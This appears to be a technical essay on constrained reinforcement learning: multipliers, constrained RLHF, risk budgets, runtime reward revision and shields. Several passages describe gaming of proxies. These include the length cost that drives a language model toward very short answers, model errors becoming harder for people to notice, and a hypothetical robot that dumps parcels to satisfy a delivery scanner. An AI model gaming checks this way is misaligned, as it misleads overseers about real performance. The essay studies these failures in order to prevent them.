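If success can be expressed as a constraint, a designer may not need a reward. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to zero and describes the whole task as a list of constraints. The multipliers then act as the weights of an ordinary reward function, except that the algorithm adjusts them.

The Sony researchers used the method to teach a six-legged robot to stand up from an arbitrary pose. At the end of the run, each of its 12 hip and knee joints had to be within 0.001 radians or 0.001 metres of its target. The robot also had to avoid falling over, keep its body off the floor, swing its legs no faster than 2 radians per second and finish level.

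Ishihara and colleagues compared the method with five hand-written rewards in simulation, using only the constraints on pose and falling to keep the comparison fair. The robot learned to reach the upright pose with the constraints but not with any of the five rewards, though they don't rule out that another reward could have worked. Two other algorithms that handle constraints also failed to learn the task, so the choice of algorithm mattered as well. A policy trained with all the constraints then stood the real robot up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

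The final policy didn't meet every limit. The constraint allowed no contact between the body and the floor, but the measured contact in simulation was 0.6%. The weights on pose, contact and leg speed rose gradually over training, which is consistent with those constraints being hard to meet. The weight on finishing level rose at first, then fell after the robot had learned to finish level.

The method suits tasks with a definite standard of success. It fits poorly with a task such as walking as fast as possible, because the designer would have to decide what speed is fast enough. Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with a reward in such cases.

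### A policy that no weight selects

Adjusting a multiplier can only lead to policies that are best for some weight. To see what this excludes, suppose the delivery robot's Medium policy makes 10.5 deliveries a day instead of 14, and everything else stays the same. Of the three policies, Medium is still the best one that keeps the crash probability below 0.01.

| Multiplier | Slow | Medium | Fast |
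|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 205 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

Medium now beats Slow only if the multiplier is below 125 and beats Fast only if it is above 214, so Medium is never the best option. Fast is best below about 205, and Slow is best above that. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using constraints instead of fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a similar example with a single variable. In that example, every penalty produces a solution that either breaks the limit or gives up more performance than the limit requires.

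Letting the multiplier move doesn't rescue Medium. The algorithm swings between Fast and Slow, and with a step size of 2,000 Fast wins three rounds in every 13. This is in fact the best solution to the constrained problem if the robot may choose its policy at random each morning. Let p be the share of days on which it uses Fast. The average crash probability reaches the limit when

0.001 + 0.039p = 0.01

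which gives p ≈ 0.23. The robot then averages 10 + 8 × 0.23, or about 11.8 deliveries a day, against 10.5 for Medium. As Roy and colleagues note, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no chance, but a constrained one may not. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a tiny example in which the best policy takes a risky action exactly half the time. They count it against safety programs that simply block risky actions, because those programs can't find this policy.

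I expect most owners who wrote "at most 1% a day" would object to the mixture, even though it meets the limit as written. On 23 days out of 100, everyone in the building faces a crash probability of 0.04, and the robot's operator could know which days those are. Over the 100 days, the mixture makes about 135 more deliveries than Medium and causes one crash on average instead of half a crash. An owner who cares only about yearly totals may find that a fair exchange.

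The designer added the constraint to stop the robot from trading crashes for deliveries, but a limit on average risk still permits that trade on some days if other days are safe enough to offset them. It also lets the robot be reckless in one corridor out of ten if it is careful in the other nine. An owner who wants every day to be safe has to limit each day's risk separately, which rules out Fast and leaves Medium as the best choice. A delivery target of 10.5 would also select Medium, provided the crash weight is below about 62.

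Some researchers set a limit for every situation the agent can be in and train a neural network to supply a separate multiplier for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such networks make training less stable, partly because they can spread a high penalty from a hazard to safe places nearby. It proposes a modified update to make the networks more stable.

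### Multipliers that swing

Even a single multiplier tends to oscillate. The standard update adds up past violations, so the penalty keeps rising until the agent complies, and by then it may be higher than necessary. Roy and colleagues saw multipliers overshoot when updated very often on data from older policies. In the arena, they settled on one multiplier update for every ten policy updates, using only the latest 2,000 steps.

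Rare violations make the swings worse. Suppose the program tests the delivery robot for 100 days before each update. A policy that crashes on 1% of days will have no crashes in about 37% of these tests, and each time the multiplier would fall even though the true crash rate is still 1%. Longer tests reduce the noise but slow the training.

Researchers have borrowed control engineers' long-standing remedies for overshoot. A PID controller responds to the current violation, its rate of change and the accumulated total, so it can reduce its correction before the agent reaches the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and shows that the standard and PID updates can be written as special cases of its method. The method reduced oscillation in simulation, but the researchers have not yet tested it on real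 robots.

When training oscillates, a team must also decide which policy to keep. The usual mathematical guarantees apply to the average over all rounds, but a team normally deploys one policy. With the altered delivery robot, stopping after a Fast round gives a policy that breaks the limit, and stopping after a Slow round gives one that makes fewer deliveries than Medium. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an update for language models that is designed to make the final policy converge. A simpler precaution is to save policies throughout training and test the promising ones on fresh runs.

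### Language models with several rewards

Developers often train a language model on a weighted sum of scores from reward models, programs that each rate one quality of an answer. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when such a score goes too high. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for human judgment.

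When the researchers trained on either reward alone, quality first rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point. When they trained on both rewards together, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points because the rewards were correlated. A designer therefore can't find the right stopping point for each reward by training on it alone.

Moskovitz and colleagues then used the proxy points as limits. In one version, the model had to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while each reward hit its proxy point. A multiplier raises a reward's weight when the reward is below its proxy point and lowers it when the reward is above. With a weighted sum, the model still earns more reward for closer wording, no matter how close the wording already is. They found that the constraints kept each reward in its useful range and improved the evaluation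 scores.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applied Roy and colleagues' indicator costs and normalised weights to larger models. The training method generates several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest of the group, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Adding the reward and costs together before this step gives more influence to components that vary more within the group. With equal multipliers, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.4 has four times the influence of a cost with a standard deviation of 0.1. Girgis and colleagues therefore put each component on the same scale before applying the multipliers.

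The test used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from camera images. The constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. Any scene with a serious violation scores zero overall. For all the trained models in the table, the components were first put on the same scale.

| Training | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
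|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights informed by earlier behaviour | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constraints | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress but left the drivable area more often, and its overall score fell below where it had started. This happened even with the second set of fixed weights, which gave 80% of the total to staying on the drivable area. With constraints, the model made less progress but left the drivable area less often, though it still missed all three 99% limits. On a second set of altered scenes, an older Lagrangian method scored slightly higher, at 0.536 against 0.516, so the benefit seems to come from using constraints more than from this particular algorithm.

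The same team trained models on school mathematics problems with short answers as the main objective and correctness as a constraint. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, using 257 tokens (word fragments) on average. An earlier method for combining several rewards shortened the answers to 127 tokens, but only 76.8% were correct.

### A budget for errors that people miss

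*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) uses a risk budget to address a subtler problem, that a model that describes images may learn to make fewer mistakes while the remaining ones become harder for people to notice. Five volunteers judged each claim about an image in up to 20 seconds, and the weight of an error is the share of them who judged the claim wrongly. Only one in five noticed that nothing in a picture showed a boat to be wooden, so calling the boat wooden has a weight of 0.8. Four in five rejected the claim that a cloudy sky was clear, so that error has a weight of 0.2.

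The risk is the model's average error rate with these weights, and the budget is the highest risk the designer will accept. The program subtracts the budget from a smoothed estimate of the risk and adds a tenth of the difference to the multiplier. With a risk of 0.20 and a budget of 0.14, for example, the multiplier rises by 0.006. In training runs with that budget, the multipliers rose early on and fell after the risk dropped below the budget.

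The table compares this method with training on correctness alone and with two fixed weights. "Hard to check" refers to questions about details that people often misjudged or took a long time to verify.

| Model | Training | Correct, all questions | Correct, hard to check | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Correctness only | 70.0% | 44.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Fixed weight 0.5 | 72.3% | 47.1% | 15.8% |
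| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Fixed weight 1 | 73.6% | 50.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Risk budget | 72.8% | 54.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correctness only | 77.8% | 58.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fixed weight 0.5 | 78.8% | 60.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fixed weight 1 | 77.5% | 59.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Risk budget | 78.3% | 64.7% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Correctness only | 77.3% | 56.8% | 14.6% |
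| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Fixed weight 0.5 | 77.4% | 57.0% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Fixed weight 1 | 78.5% | 63.8% | 12.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Risk budget | 79.0% | 65.1% | 11.8% |

The risk budget gave the lowest risk and the best results on hard-to-check questions for all three models. For LLaVA, however, it beat the better fixed weight on those questions by only 1.3 percentage points, and for both Qwen models, a fixed weight led to slightly more correct answers overall. Raising the fixed weight from 0.5 to 1 helped two models and slightly harmed the third, so a designer using fixed weights would have had to tune the weight for each model.

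The training method discards questions on which the model's answers are all right or all wrong, because there is nothing to compare. When Pang and colleagues estimated the risk only from the remaining questions, accuracy on hard questions fell by 2 to 9 points. They also had to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, which Girgis and colleagues kept, because in their method it would have cancelled the extra weight on hard questions.

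Ten people then looked for errors in image descriptions by the LLaVA model without knowing how it had been trained. They caught 70% of the original model's errors, 60% after training on correctness alone, and 77% after training with the risk budget. The sample was 100 errors per version, and the prompt encouraged the model to guess boldly, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. The drop after training on correctness alone still supports the researchers' concern about that method.

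### Choosing the limits

A fair criticism is that the designer now has to tune limits instead of weights. Pang and colleagues tried several budgets and got the best validation results with 0.10, while a budget of zero did worse on all three models. Moskovitz and colleagues needed several training runs to find their proxy points, plus a measure of quality they trusted more than the rewards. Their later version finds the points in a single run but still needs that measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used their method for comparison, also trained a model without restrictions first to see where its scores stopped tracking a better reward model.

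Using a limit instead of a weight helps a designer more when the limit means something outside the training program. A robot's owner can judge whether a 1% crash probability is acceptable without knowing how the robot learns, and that judgment needn't change when the rest of the reward does. If each delivery becomes worth twice as much, the crash weight has to double to keep the same balance, but the limit can stay at 1%. A proxy point for matching a reference reply's wording has no such outside meaning, and finding it is much like tuning a weight.

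In *Meta SAC-Lag*, Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024) go further and let the program adjust the limit according to how well the policy performs. They used this method to train a real robot arm to pour coffee without spilling it. Adjusting the limit automatically saves tuning when the limit is only a means to good behaviour, but when it represents how much risk people have agreed to bear, the program is changing what they agreed to.

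### Costs that an agent can exploit

A cost is a proxy, like a reward, and a rising multiplier increases the pressure to exploit its flaws. *LACONIC* (2026) describes an example from training language models to keep their average answer length within a token budget. The obvious cost is the number of tokens above the budget, divided by the budget, but this becomes negative for short answers. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a multiplier of 0.2, cutting an answer from 1,000 tokens to 500 earns an extra 0.1 in reward, although the longer answer was already within budget. As long as the multiplier is above zero, the model gains by writing less and can end up giving extremely short answers.

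An indicator cost avoids this by counting only answers over the limit, but it counts them all equally, however far over they are. For an agent allowed to speed 1% of the time, driving slightly over the speed limit counts the same as driving at twice the limit. If severity matters, the designer needs a second constraint or a cost that grows with the excess.

Adding a constraint can also shift the problem to behavior that isn't constrained. When Ishihara and colleagues added a limit on body contact to those on pose and falling, contact fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the robot's fastest leg movement rose from 3.0 to 8.9 radians per second. Adding a limit on leg speed then reduced it to 1.1, but contact rose to 1.0%. These are averages of ten runs, and the small changes in contact may be due to chance, but the increase in leg speed probably isn't. The multipliers could balance only the constraints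 the researchers had specified, so training didn't penalize dangerously fast leg movement until they added a limit on it.

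## Revising weights and targets while the system is running

Most agents go into service with the policy and reward weights that training produced. If conditions then change, a policy that met every limit in testing may start to break one. The road might ice over, or a delivery robot might pick up a heavier load. Training a new agent could take hours, which is too long to wait when the system is already running. For this situation, Mustafa and colleagues designed a controller that changes the weights and the target during operation.

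### A learner and a supervisor

The controller has two layers. The lower layer is a reinforcement learning program that steers the system by minimising a tracking cost. At each moment the cost is

(x − g)ᵀQ(x − g) + uᵀRu

This cost is the usual weighted sum of squares, written for several quantities at once. The vector x lists the measured quantities, such as position and heading, g lists their targets, u lists the controls, and Q and R hold the weights. The lower layer minimises the discounted total of this cost and does not account for safety limits.

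The upper layer, which Mustafa and colleagues call metacognitive, checks whether the system is staying within its limits and is likely to continue to. If not, it gives the lower layer new values of Q, R or g, chosen from a range the designer set in advance.

A designer could instead write a reward with different weights for dry roads, ice and other conditions. Mustafa and colleagues argue that such a reward can't cover every situation, because nobody can foresee every modelling error, change in the environment or intervention by an operator. They also separate the layers because it is hard to find the best policy and enforce safety limits in a single calculation when the system's dynamics are unknown.

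### Signal temporal logic

The upper layer needs requirements that a program can check. Signal temporal logic builds them from simple comparisons, such as "altitude is above 5 metres", joined by logical and temporal operators. The robustness of a requirement is positive if the system meets it, and is calculated from the robustness of its parts.

| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Altitude is above 5 metres now | Altitude minus 5 |
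| Not A | Robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The lower of the two |
| A or B | The higher of the two |
| Always A, within a time window | The lowest value in the window |
| Eventually A, within a time window | The highest value in the window |

*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone that flies at 6, 3 and 5.5 metres at three successive moments. "Always above 5 metres" has a robustness of −2, because the drone was 2 metres too low at its lowest point. "Eventually above 5 metres" has a robustness of 1, because the drone was 1 metre above the limit at its highest point. The logic also has an "until" operator, as in "stay above 5 metres until you are over the landing pad".

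### Reaching the target in time

A parked car can meet every safety limit. Mustafa and colleagues therefore add a requirement that the system must come within a distance ε of its target before a settling time t_s has passed:

eventually, between 0 and t_s: |x − g| ≤ ε

Suppose a car should reach 30 metres per second, give or take 1, within ten seconds. If it can safely reach only 25, its best robustness is 1 − 5 = −4. The upper layer then treats the target as too high and lowers it.

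Mustafa and colleagues also offer a proof that any policy with a finite total cost will meet this requirement, but the proof overlooks discounting. A car stuck 5 metres per second below its target, with a weight of 1, incurs a cost of 25 every second for ever. At a discount rate of 0.1 per second, the total is 25 / 0.1 = 250, which is finite even though the car never reaches its target speed. The separate requirement is therefore still needed.

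Their later formulas replace the robustness of "eventually" with its value at the current moment. Under a literal reading, a car that has ten seconds to accelerate from 20 to 30 metres per second is failing from the first instant. A program should instead use the highest value in the time window.

### The fitness function

At each moment, the upper layer takes the lowest robustness across all the requirements, ρ. As long as ρ is positive, it gives the system a penalty of

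2 log(1 + 1/ρ)

The penalty is 1.39 at a margin of 1 metre and 4.80 at 0.1 metres, and it grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. A violation has an infinite penalty. The fitness of a state is the discounted total of these penalties from that state onwards, so lower fitness is better, despite the name. With a discount rate of 0.5 per second, a car that always keeps a margin of 1 metre has a fitness of 2.8, and one that always keeps 0.1 metres has a fitness of 9.6.

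Nobody can wait for an infinite future, so the upper layer estimates fitness with the same trick that reinforcement learning uses for future reward. The fitness now equals the penalties over the next T seconds plus the discounted fitness at the end of them:

f(now) = penalties over the next T seconds + e^(−aT) × f(T seconds later)

where a is the discount rate. (The paper leaves out the factor e^(−aT), which the definition of fitness requires.) This lets the program learn about many states from a single drive, instead of starting a separate drive from each one.

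The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from a few measurements and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. Here the inputs include the state and the reward hyperparameters, so a drive under one set of weights also helps estimate the results of similar weights. The inputs can also include what the car can detect ahead, such as the curvature of the road.

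### Detecting a change

The upper layer compares each prediction with what happens next. Suppose the estimated fitness is 5, and the interval is short enough to ignore discounting. If the car then receives penalties of 1 and reaches a state with a fitness of 4, the prediction was right. If it receives penalties of 3 and reaches the same state, the prediction was 2 too low. Mustafa and colleagues call this difference the surprise signal.

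The upper layer revises the reward only when two conditions hold:

- The total surprise over a set period exceeds a threshold. The program first checks whether information such as an upcoming bend explains the surprise, and relearns the fitness function if it doesn't.
- The new fitness function is unlike every function in a library of acceptable ones.

The second condition avoids needless revisions. A slightly slippery road may be unexpected yet leave the car well inside its lane. However, the program compares fitness estimates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are but not which one is safer. An estimate 2 better than the library's and one 2 worse are equally far from it if both have the same uncertainty. A change that made the car much safer could therefore also trigger a revision.

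Surprise may also come from poor learning instead of a changed world. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) uses prediction errors to detect poor learning. Its supervising program tracks how much an agent's errors vary during training. When the errors become more erratic, the program quickly lowers a trust score that controls the learning rate, and it restores the score slowly as the errors settle. It never changes the reward. A system that revises its reward while running would benefit from a similar check, because new weights won't correct a bad fitness estimate.

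### Searching for the smallest sufficient change

Once both conditions hold, the upper layer looks for new hyperparameters as close as possible to the old ones. With all the weights and targets in one list θ, and the previous best list θ*, the problem is

minimise ‖θ − θ*‖, subject to the fitness function being close enough to an acceptable one

The aim is to restore safety while giving up as little performance as possible. Because the program has no formula that links the weights to safety, it uses safe Bayesian optimisation, a search method that tries one setting at a time and avoids those likely to be dangerous.

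A second Gaussian process predicts a score for every untried setting, with a confidence interval. Suppose higher scores are better and the lowest acceptable score is 10. A setting predicted to score 15, give or take 2, is eligible, but one predicted to score 18, give or take 12, is not, because it could score as low as 6. Among the eligible settings, the program considers those that could score best and those that could show more settings to be safe. It tries the one with the widest interval, updates its predictions and repeats.

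Trying each setting on the road would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Mustafa and colleagues reuse recorded data. The car drives under one stable policy with small random variations in its controls, and the program records its states and controls. The program uses this record to calculate the best policy for any new weights and to reconstruct how the car would behave under that policy. It can therefore evaluate an unsafe policy without running that policy on the car.

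The data must be recorded after the change, since data from a dry road are little help in predicting how the car will handle on ice. The car must therefore keep driving, with deliberate variations in its steering, just when its old policy has become doubtful. The theorem behind the reconstruction applies to linear systems, in which the effects of different controls add up, so it covers the paper's simulated car but not a skidding one.

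### The lane-change simulation

Mustafa and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated 1,300-kilogram car travelling at 16 metres per second. The controller handled only the steering. At 4 seconds, the target for the car's sideways position moved from 1 metre to 3 metres, which required a lane change. The safety requirement was to stay within 1 metre of the target at all times.

| Weight on | Original | Revised |
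|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 10 | 96.11 |
| Yaw angle (heading) | 10 | 1.2 |
| Slip angle | 10 | 1 |
| Yaw rate (speed of turning) | 10 | 1.5 |
| Steering effort | 2 | 1 |

With the original weights, the car changed lanes successfully while its dynamics stayed the same. When the dynamics also changed at 4 seconds, the car wavered and left the lane. The upper layer then found the revised weights, and the researchers report that the car stayed within the limit.

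Only the proportions between the weights matter. Relative to the weight on steering effort, the weight on position rose from 5 to 96, and the other three fell from 5 to between 1 and 1.5. The revised reward makes the car correct its position much more forcefully, even if it has to turn more sharply.

The result can't be true of the requirement as written, because the target jumps by 2 metres at 4 seconds and a car can't move sideways instantly. Whatever the weights, the car is more than 1 metre from its target until it has crossed half the distance. The claim makes sense if the requirement is to stay inside the old lane before the manoeuvre and inside the new one after it, with an exception for the crossing.

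The search also did not find the smallest change. The distance between the original and revised weights is about 87. Dividing all the revised weights by 9 would give the same policy and reduce the distance to about 17, though the designer's permitted range may exclude such small weights. The distance also adds together differences measured in different units. A designer who wants the smallest change should fix one weight as a reference and measure changes in the others as proportions.

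The simulation is a single example, and the paper doesn't give the size of the change in dynamics. It also doesn't compare revising the weights with using the revised weights from the start. If those weights had worked both before and after the change, the designer could have left out the upper layer. The target followed the same schedule in every run, so the experiment provides no evidence about revising targets, which the method also allows.

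### Errors in the formulas

The lowest of several robustness values is awkward to work with mathematically, because it can switch abruptly from one requirement to another. Mustafa and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, which they write as

−Σ log(e^(−ρᵢ))

The logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the sum of the robustness values. If one requirement has a robustness of 3 and another has −1, the sum is 2, so the car appears safe even though it is breaking the second requirement.

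They probably meant the standard soft minimum, which takes the logarithm after adding:

−(1/k) log(Σ e^(−kρᵢ))

*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) shows that the soft minimum never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most log(m)/k, where m is the number of values. A positive soft minimum therefore proves that the system meets every requirement, but the soft minimum can be negative even when the system meets them all comfortably. For example, with two values of 0.5 and k = 1, it is 0.5 − log 2, or about −0.19.

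In the terminology of *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023), the soft minimum of a set of requirements is "sound" but not "reverse-sound". Mustafa and colleagues claim that their approximation always has the same sign as the true minimum, and they use this to prove that the fitness is finite whenever a policy is safe. With the soft minimum, a safe car could receive an infinite penalty and trigger a needless revision. In the example, raising k to 10 gives 0.43, which has the right sign.

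"Eventually" requirements need a soft maximum, which carries the opposite risk. With k = 1, the usual version turns two values of −0.5 into about 0.19, so a car that never reaches its target appears to have reached it. Gilpin and colleagues avoid this by using a weighted average, which can't exceed the largest value.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether high or low fitness is good. Low fitness is good under its formula, but several other parts assume the opposite.

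| Part of the controller | What the formula requires | What the paper has |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | Fitness rises | Fitness "drops" |
| Surprise | An alarm when penalties exceed the prediction | An alarm when penalties fall below the prediction |
| Trigger | A revision when both conditions hold | A revision when the combined condition is "violated" |
| Search | Low scores, meaning small changes and low danger | Settings whose scores stay above a minimum |

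In the example with penalties of 3, the printed surprise formula gives 5 − 4 − 3 = −2, which is below any positive threshold, so a program that used the formula as printed would not detect the danger. In the simulation results, fitness rises as the car leaves its lane and falls towards zero after the revision, so the researchers' program probably used the right signs. Anyone rebuilding the controller would need to correct the signs in the printed formula.

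### When no setting is safe

The controller's guarantee depends on the assumption that some choice of hyperparameters leads to a safe policy that reaches its target in every circumstance. That assumption can fail for physical reasons. At 16 metres per second on ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car needs about 130 metres to stop. If a lorry blocks the whole road 50 metres ahead, the car will hit it whatever the weights or target.

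The assumption can also fail when a safe policy exists, because that policy may not have the lowest cost under any permitted setting. The delivery robot had this problem when its Medium policy made only 10.5 deliveries a day. Adding a target won't always solve the problem.

Even if a safe setting exists, the search may not find it in time. Safe Bayesian optimisation needs at least one known safe setting to start from, and the old setting may not qualify because it has just triggered an alarm. The method also guarantees safety only with high probability, and only if its statistical model is right. A practical controller therefore needs a fallback for when the search fails, such as a separate emergency program that slows the vehicle and pulls it over.

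The assumption matters less for reward hacking, which the simulation didn't test. The original weights worked until the car's dynamics changed, so that change caused the failure. Mustafa and colleagues mention reward hacking only when they remark that requiring the agent to reach its goal could have helped with OpenAI's boat race. With that requirement, the designer would have seen that the boat never finished. But the designer would first have had to write down that finishing was the goal, and could then have put it in the reward too.

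### Who may relax a limit

If the system can't reach its target without breaking a safety limit, the upper layer can lower the target or relax the limit. The 2021 controller keeps its safety limits fixed, but a sequel, *Conflict-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adjusts both the safety limits and the performance weights. Its upper layer uses a limited number of past runs to predict how the lower layer will respond to different settings. It plans its revisions ahead and makes them less often than the lower layer makes control decisions.

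The paper says that this guarantees safety in a variety of circumstances, but the guarantee changes meaning when the boundary can move. If the upper layer extends a 1-metre limit to 1.5 metres, a car 1.3 metres off course now counts as safe, even though it is no closer to its lane.

Chu and colleagues studied drones on which two features give conflicting commands. For each requirement, the user states in advance the normal version and the weakest acceptable one. When the features conflict, a program uses a model of the drone's motion to find the smallest weakening that lets the drone meet both requirements, and the actions that achieve this.

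| Requirement | Normal version | Weakest version allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Land when the battery is low | Below 40% | Below 20% |
| Deliver an organ on time | Fast enough to arrive by the deadline | Same as normal |
| Keep away from a pursuing drone | More than 10 metres | More than 2 metres |
| Stay inside the map boundary | Return to more than 20 metres from the edge | Return to more than 2 metres from the edge |

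The first two requirements come from a drone carrying an organ for transplant, and the other two come from a surveillance drone. If the transplant drone's battery falls to 35% on the way to the hospital, the program can postpone the landing so the organ arrives in time. A system with fixed priorities would have to give up one of the two requirements.

In simulation, Chu and colleagues ran 25 random scenarios for each drone and measured robustness against the original requirements. That was the right standard, since a program that relaxes its own limits will do well by the relaxed ones. On average across both requirements, weakening did better than fixed priorities for both drones. For the organ drone, the average was negative under either approach because landing and flying on are so different. Fixed priorities gave the best result for whichever requirement came first, so an operator who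 considers one requirement far more important may still prefer them.

Sometimes no weakening within the allowed range resolves the conflict. The program then chooses one of the conflicting commands, so the user's minimum no longer protects the other requirement. A designer should decide beforehand which command the program should choose in that case.

Chu and colleagues' method can relax a requirement by shortening the period it covers, as well as by lowering a threshold. The drone that flew at 6, 3 and 5.5 metres broke the rule "always above 5 metres". If the rule covers only the first moment, the same flight meets it with a margin of 1 metre. A person approving the allowed range should therefore check which real events each relaxed version would permit.

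The people who bear the risk should have a say in the choice. A hospital may accept a lower battery reserve for the sake of a patient, but people under the flight path would also be in more danger. If the limit represents an accepted chance of injury, the program needs an outer limit that it can't change, and it should record each time it uses the leeway between the two limits.

When a system's limits change, the program that checks them has to change too. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) describes a way to update such a monitor while keeping what it has already learned about whether the system meets its requirements. Updating the monitor this way was more than five times faster than restarting it and left no gap in the checking.

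Limits can also be too strict. Overcautious safeguards can stop a driving program from improving, so *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses adjustable safety limits. The algorithm estimates risk using a model of how people perceive danger on the road, and the researchers tested it in simulation and on a real vehicle. In such a system, an error in the risk model can also loosen the limit meant to guard against such errors.

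### Choosing from weights tested in advance

A controller can avoid a risky search for new weights on the road by choosing from weights that engineers have already tested. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, did this for a simulated Volkswagen van on racetracks. The van used model predictive control, in which a program plans the next few seconds with a model of the vehicle, carries out the first step and plans again. The weights set how heavily the planner penalizes jerky driving and errors in position, heading and speed.

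The researchers first searched for good sets of weights over 450 trials. They rejected any set that made the van exceed its acceleration limits or stray too far from its path anywhere on the track. This left 26 sets, some best on straights and others in bends. A reinforcement learning agent then learned to pick a set every 1.6 seconds, based on the van's current errors and the next three seconds of the planned route.

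Even before training, when its choices were essentially arbitrary, the agent followed the path about as well as a planner tuned by an expert. After training, it balanced position and speed errors better than any single set in the catalogue, including on a Las Vegas track that the researchers had not used for the search or the training.

The agent that chooses the weights has a reward of its own, which can go wrong too. Zarrouki and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for staying on its path can do best by standing still. They therefore used a reward that is high only when both errors are small:

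reward = exp[−(position error)² / 2σ₁² − (speed error)² / 2σ₂²]

Because the exponential of a sum is a product, a perfect score on position can't make up for a bad one on speed. With the settings used, a speed error of 1 metre per second cuts the reward to 14% of its maximum, even if the van is exactly on its path.

Zarrouki and colleagues say that the catalogue guarantees safety because every set of weights in it is safe. But their search tested each set on its own for a whole drive, and switching between two stable controllers can sometimes make a system unstable. The untrained agent drove well, which is encouraging but doesn't rule this out. The catalogue was also built for one model of the vehicle, and the researchers say that a change in the model would require new weights. It therefore handles bends and straights better than it would handle the sudden change in dynamics that Mustafa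 and colleagues studied.

### Blocking unsafe actions and leaving the reward alone

When the dynamics change, a controller can also keep the same reward and restrict what the agent does. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, train an agent across many versions of an environment that differ in hidden properties such as friction. While the agent runs, a program uses the agent's recent movements to estimate the current dynamics as a few numbers. The policy takes these numbers as input, so it can adapt to a slippery floor without retraining.

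A second program, the shield, checks several candidate actions before the agent carries one out. It predicts where each would lead, widens the danger zone based on its recent prediction errors, and discards any action that would end inside that zone. Kwon and colleagues found that their method balanced reward and safety better than the methods they compared it with, in simulated tests that included dynamics outside the training range.

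The shield can respond within a step or two, whereas the two-layer controller has to collect data, estimate fitness and search for new weights. The shield also leaves the safety limit where people set it. But it does nothing about a target that has become unreachable. If a car's target speed is too high for an icy road, the policy may keep trying to accelerate and the shield may keep blocking it.

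The two methods could work together: a shield would prevent immediate harm while a slower program lowers the target. The shield would also make it safer to collect the data that the search needs. However, the upper layer would have to count the blocked actions, because otherwise the car's safe behaviour could hide that its reward no longer suits the road.

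## What changing the numbers cannot repair

A designer who revises a reward between training runs, a multiplier that moves during training and a controller that changes weights on the road all adjust numbers in a formula that somebody has already chosen. They can put a misbehaving agent right only if four things are true:

- The reward contains the right components.
- Some setting of the weights and targets ranks behaviours correctly.
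- The risk check detects the failure.
- The revised agent does not exploit the check.

### Parcels left at the gate

Suppose the delivery robot finds a fourth policy. It drops every parcel at the gate, where a scanner records a delivery, and hardly ever drives among people. With a delivery target of 14 and a crash weight of w, the scores are:

| Policy | Recorded deliveries | Parcels received | Crash probability | Score |
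|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 10 | 0.001 | −16 − 0.001w |
| Medium | 14 | 14 | 0.005 | −0.005w |
| Fast | 18 | 18 | 0.04 | −16 − 0.04w |
| Dump | 14 | 0 | 0.0005 | −0.0005w |

Dump beats Medium at every positive w. Changing the target doesn't change this, because both policies record 14 deliveries and so miss any target by the same amount. With a target of 10, Slow would win as long as w stays below 32,000, but Slow makes four fewer deliveries a day than Medium, and the fix works only until the robot learns to dump ten parcels instead of fourteen.

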